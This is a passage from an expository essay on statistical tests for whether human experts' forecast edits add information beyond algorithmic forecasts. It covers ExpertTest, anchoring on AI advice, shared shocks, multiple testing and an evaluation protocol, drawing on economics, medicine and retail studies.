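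Ellison and Sargent (2009), in *A defence of the FOMC*, replied that the committee publishes a worst case as its forecast, rather than what it expects to happen. In their account, the committee doesn't fully trust the staff's model and wants a policy that would work tolerably well even if the model were wrong. To find one, it works out this worst case, which is how the economy would behave if the model were wrong in the most damaging way.

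They built a small model of the US economy with a committee that behaves this way, simulated 68 periods, and ran Romer and Romer's regression on the results.

| Simulated data | Weight on staff forecast (standard error) | Weight on FOMC forecast (standard error) | Staff MSE | FOMC MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1.22 (0.42) | −0.16 (0.24) | 3.36 | 4.26 |
| Unemployment | 1.02 (0.45) | −0.15 (0.26) | 2.80 | 3.34 |

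The pattern matches the real one, although the simulated committee is doing its job well. Ellison and Sargent accept that the committee's forecasts contain no information that the staff's lack, since that is true by construction in their model, but they reject the inference that the committee is incompetent. The same problem arose at the retailer Fildes and Goodwin studied, where planners recorded safe stock levels as forecasts.

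The weakness in this defence is that the committee's unemployment forecasts were on average 0.06 percentage points lower than the staff's, which is odd for a worst case. Ellison and Sargent answer that in their model, low unemployment together with high inflation is a sign of trouble later on. They can reproduce both this gap and the committee's higher inflation forecasts, but only by fitting the two parameters that measure the committee's distrust to those gaps. They also concede that whether committee members see their forecasts this way is debatable. So the simulation shows that a zero weight is compatible with good policymaking, but not that the committee was publishing worst cases.

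Franses, McAleer and Legerstee (2008), in *Does the FOMC Have Expertise, and Can It Forecast?*, questioned the statistical method instead. Using the same data, they found that the staff had a lower mean squared error on inflation and the committee on growth, while the two were nearly equal on unemployment. They argued that ordinary regression is unsuitable because the committee's forecast is an imperfect measure of what its members know. With a method designed for this problem, the staff forecast still did better on inflation, but neither forecast was significant for unemployment or growth.

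They also concluded that the committee has expertise, because past inflation, unemployment and growth help to explain its forecasts even after accounting for the staff's. This is weak evidence, since the staff had the same past figures and the test shows only that the committee departed systematically from the staff's forecasts. It does not show that those departures made the committee's forecasts better.

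The sample was also small given how similar the forecasts were. The July forecasts covered both the current year and the next, so up to three of the 68 forecasts were for the same outcome. In Ellison and Sargent's simulation, the standard error on the committee's weight was about 0.25, so even a true weight of 0.25 would have been hard to distinguish from zero.

Binder and Wetzel (2018), in *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited*, found that Fed policymakers had improved on the staff's forecasts in more recent years, and that they added more when the economy was weak or uncertain. Brookings' *The Fed staff forecast vs the median FOMC forecast not much difference* compared average absolute errors and found the two forecasts almost equally accurate, with highly correlated errors. Combining forecasts whose errors are similar in size and direction can't improve accuracy much, whatever the weights.

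## Testing for knowledge the machine's inputs lack

A planner can pass an encompassing test using information that was already in the software's data, such as last week's sales. The firm should then fix the model, which is probably cheaper than paying planners to make up for it. But if the planner knows something that no algorithm could work out from the recorded inputs, better modelling can't replace the planner.

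Alur and colleagues state this as a question about probability. Let X be all the inputs an algorithm could use, such as past sales, prices and planned promotions. The expert's forecast h adds nothing to X if

y ⊥ h | X

If the expert knows nothing useful beyond the machine's inputs X, the outcome y and the expert's forecast h are independent given X, so the forecast doesn't help predict the outcome among cases with the same X. For example, a planner might forecast higher sales for one of two products with identical records. An algorithm that uses only X has to give both the same forecast. If the planner's pick consistently sells more across many such pairs, the planner knows something outside X.

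An encompassing test checks whether a weighted combination of the expert's forecast and one given machine forecast lowers the error. A conditional independence test compares the expert with the inputs, and therefore with every algorithm that could be trained on them. It also covers every kind of dependence. For example, a planner might be able to tell that some products are heading for an unusual month, but not in which direction, and move those forecasts up or down by 10 at random. Then a × e averages zero, so the machine forecast encompasses the edited one. But the edits still show which forecasts to distrust, so y and h aren't independent given X.

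### Swapping forecasts between matching cases

Alur and colleagues call their test ExpertTest. It has five steps:

1. Measure how similar the inputs of every two cases are, pair the two closest cases, set them aside, and repeat until there are L pairs.
2. Calculate the expert's loss on the real data, for example the mean squared error.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two forecasts and leave the inputs and outcomes where they are.
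4. Calculate the loss on this shuffled dataset, and repeat the shuffling K times, for example 1,000.
5. Find the share of shuffled datasets with a lower loss than the real one. This is, almost exactly, the p-value: the probability that an expert with no private information would do this well by chance.

If the expert knows only the machine's inputs, two cases with the same inputs could just as easily have received each other's forecasts. The actual assignment of forecasts to cases is then one of many equally likely arrangements, so there is no reason to expect it to be among the most accurate. The analyst doesn't need to know how the expert thinks to make this comparison.

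In the ten-item example, suppose products 1 and 2 have identical records, as do 3 and 4, 5 and 6, 7 and 8, and 9 and 10. The machine forecast is the same for both products in a pair, so swapping their edited forecasts is equivalent to swapping the edits.

| Pair | Edits | Machine errors | Squared error, real edits | Squared error, swapped edits | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | +25, +15 | +10, +8 | 274 | 314 | +40 |
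| 3 and 4 | −20, +10 | −6, +4 | 232 | 832 | +600 |
| 5 and 6 | −20, −10 | −12, +2 | 208 | 488 | +280 |
| 7 and 8 | +10, +25 | −4, +14 | 317 | 857 | +540 |
| 9 and 10 | −10, −15 | −8, −6 | 85 | 65 | −20 |

Five pairs allow only 2⁵ = 32 swap patterns, so we can check them all. Two do at least as well as the real edits: swapping nothing, and swapping only 9 and 10. The p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06.

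Five pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, since even a perfect result would give a p-value of 1/32, or about 0.03. The count above treats the tie between the real edits and themselves as evidence against the expert. ExpertTest breaks ties by coin toss, which would give about 0.047 on average. The treatment of this one tie therefore decides whether the result passes the usual 5% threshold.

The encompassing test gave a much smaller probability, 0.6%, on the same data. In that test, raising the forecast for product 1 and cutting the one for product 5 both count in the expert's favor. ExpertTest does not use that comparison, because the two products have different records and an algorithm might have told them apart.

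Swapping the edits of items i and j changes the total squared error by 2(eᵢ − eⱼ)(aᵢ − aⱼ). An expert therefore does well on the test by giving the higher edit to the product that needed it, whatever the size of the edits. Halving or doubling every edit would leave the result at 2 out of 32. If an expert cuts every forecast by the same amount, every swap produces a tie. The test would also miss the planner who senses that a month will be unusual but not in which direction, so with squared error it detects only some departures from conditional independence.

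### When the matches are imperfect

Real records seldom contain identical cases. If one product in a pair has a slightly bigger promotion, a planner who only reads the promotion calendar will forecast more sales for it, and it will probably sell more. Swapping the forecasts then raises the error, and the test wrongly indicates that the planner has knowledge that the machine's inputs lack.

Alur and colleagues put a limit on this mistake. If the analyst rejects whenever the share in step 5 is at most α, the chance of rejecting when the expert knows only X is no more than

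α + [1 − (1 − ε)ᴸ] + 1/(K + 1)

For an expert who knows only X, ε is how far the odds of the two possible arrangements are from 50–50 in the worst-matched pair. If the cases in every pair are identical, ε is 0. If the odds in the worst pair are 51–49, five pairs can raise the false rejection rate by up to 5 percentage points. A hundred pairs can raise it by up to 63 points, which makes the guarantee almost worthless. The analyst can't calculate ε without a model of how the expert forecasts.

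Using more pairs makes the test better at detecting real knowledge, but the pairs are less closely matched. In one simulation, the outcome depended on three recorded inputs plus noise, and the expert knew only those inputs. When all 500 cases were paired, the test wrongly found private knowledge every time.

The test did much better with fewer pairs. Alur and colleagues used 100 pairs from 1,000 simulated cases for the expert who sees U, from the opening section. The test detected the expert's knowledge 94% of the time, although this expert's mean squared error was twice the machine's. When they matched cases on U as well, so that there was nothing left to detect, it rejected the null hypothesis 3% of the time. In another simulation, each pair contained one event that happened and one that didn't. With 150 pairs, an expert who ranked about 60% of them correctly was detected in 80% of trials.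 With 25 pairs, the expert had to rank about 75% correctly to be detected as often.

Close matches become scarce as the number of inputs grows. By the paper's formula, halving the distance between matched cases takes about eight times as much data with three inputs and about 500 times as much with nine. For records with many inputs, Alur and colleagues suggest training one model on the inputs alone and another on the inputs plus the expert's forecast, then checking which predicts new cases better.

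### Physicians and bleeding patients

Alur and colleagues ran ExpertTest on the 3,617 emergency-room patients from the opening section, who had come to three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. Physicians had been less accurate than a simple rule based on the Glasgow-Blatchford score. Alur and colleagues treated each decision to admit as a forecast that the patient would need hospital care. They paired patients on the nine characteristics behind the score and shuffled the decisions 1,000 times. All pairs had identical inputs except 265 of the 1,808 in the last row.

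| Pairs | Pairs in which a swap matters | Of these, physicians admitted the right patient in | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 5 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 13 | 12 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 23 | 21 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 42 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 70 | 66 | below 0.001 |

Swapping the physicians' decisions within a pair changes their accuracy only if they admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two needed care. Of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, 44 met these conditions, and in 42 of those the physicians had admitted the patient who needed care. The chance of doing at least that well by tossing a coin is less than one in ten billion.

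The result doesn't depend on how much worse a missed bleed is than a needless night in hospital, because every swap that changes the number of mistakes adds or removes one of each kind. This answers the main objection to the accuracy comparison, which penalized physicians for being cautious.

However, the score's inputs are crude. It records pulse, for example, only as high or not, so a physician could beat it just by reading the monitor. Alur and colleagues therefore repeated the test with exact values for pulse, blood pressure and two blood measurements. No two patients matched exactly on these values, but the differences within the 1,000 pairs were very small. Physicians still admitted the right patient in 36 of the 42 pairs that mattered.

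Even so, the test covers only those nine characteristics. Patients' medications and medical history might give an algorithm some of the information the physicians had. The decision to admit can also affect the outcome, because a hospital gives urgent treatment only to patients it admits, and patients who received such treatment counted as having needed care. This problem is reduced because specialists, rather than the emergency physicians, usually decided on treatment, and because discharged patients who returned within 30 days also counted as having needed care.

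### Groups that the algorithms can't tell apart

ExpertTest can show that physicians know something the inputs lack, but not for which patients. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of the bleeding patients into 669 groups, each with identical inputs. Most groups had only a handful of patients, too few to judge physicians group by group. With X-ray images as inputs, hardly any two cases would match.

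*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, by three of the same researchers, offers a way around this. The analyst first chooses a class of models that could realistically do the job. The next step is to sort the cases into groups so that, within each group, no model f in the class has more than a weak relationship with the outcome:

|Cov(f(X), y | group)| ≤ α

Here α is a small number that sets how weak the relationship has to be. To these models, all the cases in a group look more or less the same. The analyst then fits a separate regression of outcomes on human forecasts in each group. For forecasts and outcomes between 0 and 1, the researchers prove that

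MSE of the regression + 4 Cov(y, h)² ≤ MSE of any model in the class + 2α

The regression beats every model in the class whenever the human forecasts vary enough with the outcomes, and it gives those forecasts no weight when they don't vary with the outcomes at all.

For example, suppose that half of the events in a group happen, and no model can do better than forecasting 50% for each. The machine's mean squared error is 0.25. An expert answers yes or no, equally often, and is right 70% of the time. Treated as forecasts of 100% and 0%, the answers have an error of 0.30, worse than the machine's. The regression turns them into forecasts of 70% and 30%, and the error falls to 0.21. The covariance is 0.1, so the gain given by the theorem is 4 × 0.1² = 0.04, which equals the reduction from 0.25 to 0.21.

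With only a few models, the groups are easy to find. Each model gives nearly the same forecast for every case in a group. For very large classes of models, the researchers use an algorithm that keeps improving a forecast until no model in the class can improve it much. Cases with similar final forecasts form a group.

They tested the method on 500 chest X-rays, each of which eight AI models and three radiologists had checked for a collapsed lung. They treated the majority vote of five other radiologists as the truth. Overall, the radiologists and the models performed statistically indistinguishably. But among the 148 patients whom all eight models had marked as having the condition, the radiologists could partly tell which were healthy. In this group, each radiologist's answers correlated more strongly with the truth than any model's did.

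This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that gives the same answer for everyone has a correlation of zero. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 didn't. Marking everyone as sick therefore produced 42 mistakes, while the three radiologists made 41, 51 and 41.

Their answers were still useful. Of the 113 patients the first radiologist called sick, 79% were sick. Of the 35 the same radiologist called healthy, 49% were sick. Using those percentages as forecasts would lower the Brier score in this group from 0.203 to 0.187, though this calculation uses the same patients to set and test the percentages.

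The radiologists also saw only the X-rays, so they had no information that the models' inputs lacked. They read some images better than these eight models, all from 2021 or earlier, and a better model might close the gap. Using other radiologists' votes as the truth probably helped the radiologists too.

In another test, people looked at photos of groups who had tried an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The models were decision trees up to five levels deep that used 33 features of each photo, such as the number of people and their ages. A forecast built from these trees was right 72.2% of the time, against 67.3% for the best set of human participants. But human guesses correlated with the outcome within every set of photos that the trees couldn't divide any further. People saw the whole photo, so they may have had information outside the 33 features.

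### Knowing something is not the same as using it

When ExpertTest rejects conditional independence, there is some way to use the expert's forecasts that would improve on the inputs alone. The test doesn't identify that way, measure how much it would help, or show that the expert's current edits improve the forecasts. In the ten-item example, the p-value is 0.06 both when the firm keeps the full edits, which makes the forecasts worse, and when it halves the edits, which makes the forecasts much better.

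Alur, Laine and colleagues ran into this with the bleeding patients. Their grouping method, used with small decision trees, produced seven groups, and physicians' decisions still helped to predict outcomes within them. They then fitted a regression on the physicians' decisions in each group and tested it on 724 held-out patients. The mean squared error was 0.136 with the physicians' decisions and 0.144 without them, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The 95% intervals, 0.121–0.154 and 0.128–0.161, overlap a lot. Comparing intervals is a blunt test when both sets of forecasts cover the same patients, and a paired test such as Diebold-Mariano might have been more sensitive. Still, although the physicians very clearly knew something the machine's inputs lacked, their decisions lowered the error by only about 6%.

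The groups may be more useful for deciding when to ask a physician. For each of the seven groups, a hospital could admit everyone, discharge everyone or leave the decision to the physician, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. One policy consults physicians in only one group and automates 86% of decisions. It admits 97.4% of the patients who need care and 53.6% of those who don't, compared with 77.0% for physicians. However, Alur and colleagues point out that guidelines expect an automated rule to catch at least 99% of patients who need care. They also chose the best policies using the same 724 patients on whom they report the results, so the results probably look somewhat better than they would on new patients.

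### Advisers who act on what they know

Physicians and planners were, at least roughly, predicting outcomes that their forecasts didn't change, but many experts use their knowledge to change the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted ExpertTest to this situation using data from Georgia State University. In a randomized trial that began in 2016, the university had given some students intensive advising, supported by software that flagged those at risk. The program raised the graduation rate by 7% after six years. The adapted test examined whether advisers had used knowledge that the software lacked.

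Advisers recorded which of 20 types of help they gave in each meeting. The analysis covers 424 students and 3,507 meetings. Schechtman and colleagues paired students with similar backgrounds in the same semester and swapped the help they had received. They then checked whether the real records of help predicted good grades, or enrollment in the next term, better than the swapped records. They also tested for links with bad outcomes, because advisers who spot students in trouble will help people who then do worse than average, even if the help works.

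Five types of help were associated with student outcomes at p-values below 0.05, after a correction for 40 tests on each outcome. Working on a degree plan was associated with better grades. Telling students to make an appointment, correct their schedule or deal with problems in their progress was associated with worse grades. Recommending a schedule was associated with returning the next term. These five types made up 67% of the help given, so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that advisers plausibly used knowledge the software lacked to target two out of three interventions.

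That estimate is too high. It counts every use of the five types, including routine ones, and all five p-values were between 0.039 and 0.05. One adviser kept incomplete records, and without that adviser's students the p-value for recommending a schedule rises to 0.16. Excluding schedule recommendations lowers the share from 67% to 48%.

The matching is a bigger problem because it used information from when students enrolled, such as high school grades and test scores, but left out their earlier college grades. An adviser who simply reacted to last term's bad grades would seem to have private knowledge, although an algorithm could easily use those grades.

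Even perfect matching wouldn't establish whether an adviser's actions show expertise. Schechtman and colleagues say that an action shows expertise if it helps the student, if the adviser chose it because of information the algorithm lacks, and if it helps more because of that information. They prove that records of inputs, actions and outcomes can't establish all three conditions. An adviser who picks the students who will benefit can leave the same records as one who helps students at random, if the help happens to work for some of them.

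They therefore also read 1,594 comments advisers had written about their meetings. One adviser had arranged nearby classrooms for a student whose health condition made walking difficult. Others had followed up with students who missed appointments or had no permanent home. These comments are good evidence that advisers used information the software didn't have. But some students had come in to ask about next term's schedule and were probably planning to return whatever the adviser told them.

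## What can distort the tests

The tests so far treat each record as a separate, fair comparison between a person and a machine, but real records often aren't. Planners choose which forecasts to edit, one heatwave can raise a whole month's sales, and a forecast can change the outcome it was meant to predict. Most of the remedies work only if the firm sets them up before collecting the records.

### People choose what to edit

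Suppose a machine's forecasts miss by an average of 5 units for 80 ordinary products and 20 units for 20 products with a promotion. A planner edits only the forecasts for the promoted products and cuts their average miss to 12 units. An analyst who compares edited forecasts with unedited ones finds average misses of 12 and 5 units, and wrongly concludes that editing more than doubles the error. Comparing forecasts for the same 20 products before and after the edit shows that editing reduced the error by 40%.

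That 40% still applies only to the products the planner chose to edit. The planner probably left the other 80 alone because there was nothing to add, so a manager who orders edits to all 100 is unlikely to get the same result.

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a field experiment at a chain of spare parts shops, where merchants could override the forecasts behind an inventory algorithm for some products but not others. In the web appendix, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele split the 17,476 products by gross margin. In the high-margin half, the mean squared error was 1.81 where merchants could override forecasts and 2.55 where they couldn't. In the low-margin half, it was 2.69 with merchants and 2.18 without, though that difference could be due to chance. Among established products, merchants also overrode high-margin forecasts slightly more often and by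 larger amounts. Their record on high-margin products, which they cared about most, would have been a poor guide to their record on the rest.

To learn what a planner could add across its whole product range, a firm has to pick products at random and ask the planner to forecast each one. It should also record the forecasts the planner reviewed and left unchanged, since choosing not to change a forecast is also a decision.

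### Shared shocks

The ten fictional products all come from one month, so a single event could affect all of them. If any two values of a × e from the same month have a correlation of ρ, then n products provide only as much evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten products and a correlation of 0.3, that is 2.7. With a hundred products it is 3.3, and no number of products can raise it much further.

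With this correlation, the encompassing result for the ten items would no longer be significant. Shared shocks would make the average less reliable and make the ten values look more alike than they should. Correcting for both means dividing the original statistic of 3.14 by about 2.3, which leaves 1.4, below the 1.83 needed at the 5% level. The firm would need more than one month of data to estimate ρ and make this correction.

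The usual remedy is to average a × e, or the loss differential, over all products in a month and treat each month as one observation. Two years of records then give 24 observations, however many products the firm sells, so the analyst needs the small-sample corrections to the Diebold-Mariano test.

Questions that look unrelated can also depend on one event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of forecasts made in September 2024 about US policy in 2025, many of which depended on the presidential election. Suppose each of 100 such events has a 90% chance if one party wins and a 10% chance if the other does, and the parties are equally likely to win. The best forecast for every question is 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who bets on the first party and forecasts 90% every time scores 0.09 on average if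 that party wins and 0.73 if it loses.

The gambler's average score is 0.41, much worse than the careful forecaster's 0.25, but the gambler wins half the time, and another thousand questions wouldn't change that. So the winner of a contest with many entrants is likely to be someone overconfident who guessed right. Paleka and colleagues recommend scoring forecasters over several separate periods. Both the forecast dates and the outcome dates have to differ between periods, so that the election result is still unknown in only one period.

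### The best record out of many

Suppose a firm tests 40 planners, none of whom knows anything useful. At the 5% level, two will pass on average, and the chance that at least one does is 87%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.125% here. The expert in the ten-item example had an encompassing probability of 0.6%, which is strong evidence if the firm tested only that expert, but not if it tested 40 and picked the best.

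*Do Any Economists Have Superior Forecasting Skills?* (Qu, Timmermann and Zhu, 2020) tested whether any firm in a Bloomberg survey forecast US economic data more accurately than the simple average of all the firms' forecasts. In 1,001 comparisons, each of one firm on one variable, the firm was significantly more accurate in 20. If every firm were exactly as accurate as the average, about 50 would pass by luck. A test that took all 1,001 comparisons into account left one winner, which disappeared when the researchers required at least 25 forecasts per firm. The economists still showed some skill, because under the same strict procedure 49 firms beat a simple model that predicts each variable from its own previous value.

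The winner of a contest may not be among the best forecasters. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, considers 100 events that each have a 50% chance. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and has a total squared error of exactly 25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random averages 26, but has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster.

Aldous then simulated contests with 300 people and 100 questions, in which each person's typical error was between 0 and 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate person, and the very most accurate never won. The most accurate people gave nearly identical answers and got nearly identical scores, while the scores of less accurate people varied more, so a few of them scored higher by luck. The effect weakened when the whole field was less accurate. The simulation assumes that contestants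 make independent errors, which Aldous concedes is unrealistic for people who see the same evidence.

A firm that picks its best planner from past records should score that planner again on new forecasts, because any luck in those records won't carry over.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

When stock runs out, a planner's edit can look accurate whether or not the planner knew anything, because sales equal the forecast used to order the stock. Suppose customers want 120 units, the machine forecasts 100 and a planner raises that to 110. The firm stocks 110 and sells all of them, so the edit looks perfect. If the planner had cut the forecast to 90, the firm would have sold 90, and that edit would have looked perfect too. In both cases, the best weight on the edit appears to be 1.

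Leaving out products that sold out can distort the test, because it removes the cases where demand was highest. The firm can instead record when each product ran out and estimate the sales it missed, but the estimate may be wrong.

A randomized experiment is more reliable. A computer picks some products at random, and the firm orders those according to the machine's forecast, whatever the planner thinks. The firm then compares outcomes such as profit between these products and those where planners can override the forecast. The spare parts experiment used this approach. Kesavan and colleagues checked that the two groups were alike on five characteristics, such as margin and supplier size, and found no significant difference at the 5% level, though one came close. Allowing overrides raised profit by 4.92% on average.

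### Newer data

Software may issue a forecast on Monday and a planner may edit it on Thursday, after three more days of sales. If the edit improves the forecast, the whole gain may come from the extra sales data. The firm can check by rerunning the software on Thursday's data and comparing the planner's forecast with the new one. Where that isn't possible, it can compare only forecasts made about the same number of days before the outcome. Qu and colleagues, for example, used only forecasts recorded between 7 and 10 days before the official figure came out.

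When analysts reconstruct an AI system's forecast after the event, the test favors the machine because later information can slip in. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese peace group Nihon Hidankyo among pages dated January to September 2024. One result, supposedly from January, mentioned the Nobel Prize the group won in October. The safest remedy is to save each forecast when the system issues it.

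### Anchoring on the machine's number

A person who has seen the machine's forecast tends to stay near it, an effect that psychologists call anchoring. To measure it, researchers compare what people say before and after seeing advice:

weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment)

If a planner would have forecast 130 alone, sees a machine forecast of 100 and settles on 115, the weight of advice is 15/30, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the planner ignored the machine, and 1 means the planner adopted its forecast.

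Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again while seeing an AI system's estimates. The AI estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first estimate, and its influence grew under time pressure. The experts were more accurate overall with the AI, but in about 7% of cases they abandoned a correct judgment to follow wrong advice from the AI.

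The study probably overstates the AI's influence on the experts somewhat, because they never did a second round without the AI. Their estimates vary from one day to the next, so if the AI was usually close to the truth, a second estimate made without it would often have moved towards its number anyway.

Anchoring on the machine forecast does not change the encompassing statistic if the planner always anchors to the same degree. If m is the machine forecast, x is the forecast the planner would make alone and w is the weight of advice, then the edit is a = (1 − w)(x − m). With w = 0.5, every edit is half the gap between the two forecasts. The edits contain the same information at half the scale, so the best weight on them doubles. Anchoring may also improve the forecasts of a planner who would otherwise adjust too far.

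Deferring to a machine forecast does harm when the person would have done better alone. In the *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) experiments, people who saw a wrong answer from an AI system did worse than people working alone. When a person defers in this way, their edit understates what they knew, and no fixed weight on the edit can recover that knowledge. Language models can lose independence in a similar way if they look up a prediction market before forecasting, and their forecasts then add less to the crowd's.

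### Three ways to collect a judgment

| Design | What the firm can learn | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person sees the machine's forecast and edits it | Whether the edits add information | No record of what the person thought alone |
| The person judges, then sees the machine's forecast and revises | The person's own view, and whether revising improves it | The person must know when to trust the machine |
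| The person and the machine judge separately, and a rule combines them | The person's own view, and the best weight on it | The person can't catch an obvious machine error |

People anchor less on a machine's answer when they make their own judgment first. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of medical imaging, people who recorded a provisional decision before seeing the AI system's were less likely to agree with the AI, and the extra step didn't slow them down. But they were less likely to agree even when the AI was right.

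If the person forecasts without seeing the machine's forecast, they never have to decide whether to trust it. For numerical forecasts, the firm can replace the person's edit with the gap x − m between the blind forecast x and the machine's forecast m, and estimate the best weight on that gap.

For yes-or-no questions, a simple version needs no past data. In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a person and a machine each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the others' answers.

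Suppose people are right 70% of the time, the machine is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The tree is right in three situations:

- The first person and the machine are both right: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.
- The first person is right, the machine is wrong and the second person is right: 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.098.
- The first person is wrong, the machine is right and the second person is right: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.168.

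The tree is right 82.6% of the time, a little better than the machine alone, and needs 1.38 people per question on average. A majority vote of three people, with the third voting only to break a tie, would be right 78.4% of the time and need 2.42 people on average.

Real judgments aren't independent, which can erase the gain over the machine. If a person and the machine tend to make the same mistakes, they agree on wrong answers and nobody asks the second person. If two people tend to make the same mistakes, they can outvote a machine that was right. Berger and colleagues simulated the tree using recorded judgments from six datasets, including two sets of geopolitical forecasts. In all six, the tree beat the majority vote by 2 to 10 percentage points and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments, but the machine alone was more accurate than the tree.

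*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, compares the tree with the more common practice of showing people the AI system's answer and letting them decide. It covers ten datasets and more than 41,000 human decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and misleading headlines. The tree was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points.

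The difference came from the third or so of cases in which the first person and the AI disagreed:

| When the person and the AI disagreed | Advised person chose the right answer | Second person in the tree chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 34% | 71% |
| The AI was wrong | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not they should have. This helped them when the AI was wrong, and in those cases they did much better than the tree. But the AI was right 77% of the time, so the tree was more accurate overall. In the example above, an advised person with the rates in the table would be right about 75% of the time, compared with 83% for the tree.

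The tree used a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so some of its gain may come from extra labor rather than from keeping judgments separate. Berger and colleagues also built the tree from answers that people had already given, so they haven't shown how it performs in a working organisation. The tree depends on competent people too, and it did slightly worse than AI advice when the second person was a low performer. AI advice with explanations beat the tree in 3 of 16 comparisons, all on a task where people alone did barely better than chance.

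### How many forecasts a test needs

Let r be the correlation between the edits and the machine errors. For small r, the statistic in a test of whether the edits contain information averages about r√n, where n is the number of independent forecasts. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs a statistic above 1.645. To exceed that 80% of the time, the statistic has to average 0.84 more, or about 2.49. Setting r√n equal to 2.49 gives

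n = 6.2 / r²

Once the software has corrected any constant bias, applying a fixed weight to the edits can remove at most a fraction r² of the machine's remaining squared error.

| Correlation r | Independent forecasts needed | Largest possible cut in MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 69 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 620 | 1% |
| 0.05 | 2,500 | 0.25% |

A more exact formula gives similar answers. The manual page for *power onecorrelation*, a command in the statistics program Stata, shows that 24 cases are needed to detect a correlation of 0.5. With only 15 cases, the test would miss such a correlation 40% of the time.

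Ten records were enough for the fictional expert because the correlation is 0.88. Reliably detecting an expert with a correlation of 0.05 takes about 2,500 records, and even perfect weighting would cut the mean squared error by only 0.25%. Few firms would find that worth a planner's salary, so a firm should first decide on the smallest gain that would matter and then collect enough records to detect it.

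The forecasts have to be independent. With ten products a month and a correlation of 0.3 between their results, each month counts as only 2.7 independent forecasts, so reaching 69 takes 26 months. Testing 40 planners at the stricter 0.125% level raises the requirement for r = 0.3 from 69 forecasts to about 166 for each planner.

### A protocol

A firm that wants a reliable answer can take these steps in order:

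1. Log the machine forecast before anyone sees it, then log each edit with its author, time and reason. The time shows whether the planner had newer data, and the reason lets the firm test promotions separately from hunches. A forecast that the planner reviewed and left alone counts as an edit of zero.
2. Have a computer choose a random share of the forecasts, say one in ten, before anyone reviews them. If the forecast affects the outcome, act on the machine's number for these and compare results with the rest. If it doesn't, hide the machine's number and ask the planner for a blind forecast.
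3. Fix the test before the outcomes arrive. Write down the error measure, the number of planners to test, the significance threshold and the number of records needed, and treat each month as one observation if products share shocks. Someone who chooses the direction of a one-sided test after seeing the data doubles the chance of a false positive.
4. Estimate the weight on the edits from earlier records and score it on later ones, for example by fitting it on two years and testing it on the third. Compare it with the machine alone, the whole edit and half of each edit. If the estimated weight doesn't beat the half on the later records, use the half.

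## Results when people edit business, financial and weather forecasts

The broadest evidence on planners' edits comes from about 147,000 demand forecasts. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) applied the same analysis to publicly available data from six studies, so that differences in method couldn't explain differences between companies. Edits typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products, though results varied between datasets. Increases were more likely to make a forecast worse, while cuts typically helped, particularly large ones, as they had at the four British companies twenty years earlier. Correcting the edited forecasts for bias improved accuracy further.

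A success rate of just over half is better than random edits would achieve. By the zero-to-two rule, a random edit fails if it goes the wrong way or is more than twice the size of the correction needed. If edits and machine errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, 35% of edits help when they are typically as large as the errors, and 25% help when they are twice as large. Only very small random edits come close to 50%. Over many months, random edits would also add their mean squared size to the mean squared error, making the forecasts for almost every product worse. Planners who improve the forecasts for half of their products are therefore doing better than chance.

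When cutting a forecast improves it, the planner needn't have special knowledge, because a habit of cutting also helps when the software forecasts too high. Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. Planners seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or only weakly related to future sales. In *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, a talk on the same data, Fildes and Goodwin (2024) gave reasons for editing that are unrelated to new information, such as optimism or a large error in the previous forecast.

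A recent error can be a useful cue, as it was in the airline data of Bates and Granger, but software can react to it too. The reanalysis mainly compares accuracy before and after editing, and it found a modest improvement for about half of the products. Its evidence leans against the idea that planners know something the inputs lack. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) notes that company case studies often find that editing brings a small net improvement but takes up valuable working hours.

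### When an AI system makes the first forecast

Many older forecasting systems relied mainly on each product's past sales. Newer ones also use prices, weather and holidays, so planners have less information that the systems lack.

*Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) examines 30 million forecasts that a large European retailer bought from an AI supplier in 2019, each for one product in one store on one day. Planners changed roughly 5% of them, or about 1.5 million, and half of the changes improved the forecast, according to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from KLU, the logistics university where the study began. On average, the changes did not make the forecasts more accurate.

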